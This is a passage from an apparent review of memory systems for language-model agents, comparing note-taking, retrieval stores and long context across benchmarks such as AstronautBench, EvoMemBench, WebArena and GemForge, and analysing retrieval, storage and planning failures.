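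At the end, 14 to 18 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 44 correct answers lacked support from its own evidence. All four correct answers about locations had support, but only two of the six about the game's story did, and none of the three about timing. Some of the unsupported answers may have come from pretraining. Alternatively, the judges may have rejected frames that showed the right object without naming it, because they had no reference pictures. Asking each model the same questions before its first loop, and allowing it to guess, would measure prior knowledge more directly.

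The agent used old evidence. After loop 8, 21 of its 44 correct answers cited only loop 1. Each loop can contain about 23,600 control steps, so some of that evidence may have been well over 100,000 steps old. The records preserved the evidence, so the model only had to find the right ones. As with ELMUR over a million steps, retaining information is not the hard part once the agent has stored the right information.

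### Memory systems against plain long context

Notes and searchable stores are worth having only if they beat leaving the text in the context. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMemBench*, tested 15 memory systems on this question in May 2026, all with the model DeepSeek-V3.2:

- search over past text: BM25 (a keyword search), Qwen3-Emb-4B and GraphRAG
- short working summaries: MemAgent and MemoBrain
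- general stores of facts and events: Mem0, A-MEM, MemOS and MemoryOS
- saved procedures and lessons: AWM, SkillWeaver, AgentKB, ACE and ReasoningBank
- a memory whose design changes with experience: MemEvolve

The controls were DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash with no memory system.

In one test, the agent uses software tools to carry out a long series of requests, and later requests refer back to earlier ones. If the record exceeds a set number of tokens, the program cuts off the oldest part.

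| Success rate on 200 tasks | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | 28.5% | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with ReasoningBank, the best system | 43.0% | 49.5% | 48.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash alone | 50.5% | 65.5% | 62.0% |

ReasoningBank helped most when the program had cut the record, and less when more of it fitted. At 128,000 tokens, six of the 15 systems did worse than DeepSeek alone. Switching to Gemini-3-Flash helped more than any memory system did. (The table leaves out a fourth setting, 64,000 tokens, because its results look unreliable. They include success rates such as 73.2% on 50 tasks, which is impossible if each task counts once as a success or failure.)

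The memory systems were better at finding old facts than at replacing them. On LongMemEval, a test of recall from long conversations, DeepSeek scored 32.3% alone and 52.0% with Mem0. On a test where later statements overrule earlier ones, it scored 65.0% alone and at most 54.0% with a memory system. A search can return the outdated version of a fact as easily as the new one. This resembles the conflict between keeping and replacing cues in Endless T-Maze, except that here the store can hold both the old and new facts.

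Wang and colleagues also tested whether knowledge from one question helps with later questions on the same background material. They conclude that memory helps on difficult tasks and can hurt on easy ones. On the hardest third of tasks, DeepSeek scored 0.0% without memory and 13.0% with ACE. On the easiest third, it scored 52.1% without memory and at most 50.0% with it.

But the researchers had sorted the material by how well DeepSeek did alone. Material on which it happened to do badly went into the hard group, so almost any second attempt would look like an improvement there and a decline in the easy group. ACE's 13.0% is also an average over four categories, and 8.3 points of it come from a category with apparently only nine hard questions, of which ACE answered three correctly. Averaged over all three difficulty levels, DeepSeek scored 21.6% alone and between 20.0% and 24.8% with the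 memory systems, so memory made little difference.

Memory across episodes helped much more when the tasks shared a procedure. On 50 vehicle-control tasks, DeepSeek succeeded 36% of the time on its own and 88% of the time with a keyword search over its earlier episodes. On household tasks that involved placing two objects, A-MEM raised the success rate from 57.8% to 84.4%. No system was best on every kind of task.

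### Different runs and different orders

The notes an agent writes depend on what happened to it, so a lucky or unlucky start can affect everything that follows. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, August 2026) measured this by running AWM and ReasoningBank three times each on three collections of web-browsing tasks. Unlike a trial, each collection consists of different tasks, and the agent carries its notes from one task to the next. Most of the experiments used GPT-5-mini.

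The researchers compared the spread of results for each of the two methods with that of the agent without notes in 12 groups of tasks, making 24 comparisons. The standard deviation was higher with notes in 17, lower in five and the same in two. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and both methods share the same 12 baselines, but chance would not usually produce this many increases. In one group, ReasoningBank's best and worst runs were 10.4 percentage points apart, compared with 2.1 for the agent without notes. A single run, as in AstronautBench, can't show whether a difference of that size is real.

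Task order made a larger difference to the average. On the 812 tasks in WebArena, the agent without notes succeeded 54.8% of the time. ReasoningBank raised this to 56.3% in the standard order, a difference within the noise. The early tasks in that order are easier, so the agent can start with notes from successes. In one random order, the notes lowered success below the rate without notes, to 49.8% with ReasoningBank and 49.1% with AWM.

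This happened partly because the model writing the notes lacked information about what the agent could do. It kept recommending programming interfaces (APIs), although the agent could only use a browser. Ye and colleagues recovered 31% of the loss by adding a description of the environment, feedback from it and the criteria for success.

### Storing, retrieving, exploring and acting

As with the bad advice about APIs, the agent failed to store the right thing in one run of GemForge, a Learn2Play game in which the player combines ingredients into gems. The agent, which used EvoTest and Opus 5, tried to fuse jade with opal and got slag. Its new prompt included a rule never to fuse any gems of that level or the next, although the agent had tried only one pair. With a full transcript, it could at least have seen how little evidence supported the rule. It scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 points out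 of a possible 791.

Summaries can also leave out details the agent needs later. In the tool-use test with 16,000 tokens, MemAgent and MemoBrain succeeded 26.0% and 25.0% of the time, slightly below the 28.5% for DeepSeek alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that compression removed exact names and settings, though the differences are small enough to be noise.

Retrieval failures are easiest to see in AstronautBench because its agent keeps every record. After the third loop, 21 of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers became correct for the first time or became correct again. Of those, 12 cited only evidence from earlier loops, so the agent had already seen what it needed but had not used it to answer correctly. Across all loops, answers became correct 59 times, but only 44 were correct at the end, so answers went from correct to incorrect at least 15 times. Since the agent still had the records, either it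 failed to find or use them, or some of the earlier correct answers were guesses.

Poor exploration often follows from a bad note, so the two are hard to separate. In another GemForge run, Opus 5 in OpenCode concluded from one failed fusion that it should "never combine tier-3 gems", then repeated a plan worth 426 points. Li and colleagues also compared the three best students in each fixed game with agents using Opus 5. The agents' consecutive episodes were more alike (0.66, where 1 means identical actions) than the students' (0.54). After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time and the agents 22%. The comparison favours the students, because the researchers selected them for their high best scores.

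An agent can also know the rules and still play badly. In Haunted Inn, the player has to give each guest a room without breaking hidden taboos. In one run, Opus 5 had written down the relevant taboos but filled the rooms one guest at a time, until no safe room remained for the last guest. In the next episode, its memory again held the right facts, but this time it planned ahead and kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest options. These cases come from individual transcripts, so they show that each kind of failure happens but not how often.

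The agent in AstronautBench stopped discovering rumours for reasons that don't fit any one category. It kept reaching places and adding records, so its memory had not simply stopped working. It may have explored the wrong places, run out of time in each loop, or chosen good actions that it could not carry out with the gamepad. Yu and Tian suggest distinguishing between these explanations by giving the agent knowledge or reliable control. If an agent with correct notes still revealed nothing new, better memory alone would not be enough. If it did make progress, the next test would be to give it only the recordings needed to write those notes and see whether it writes them itself.
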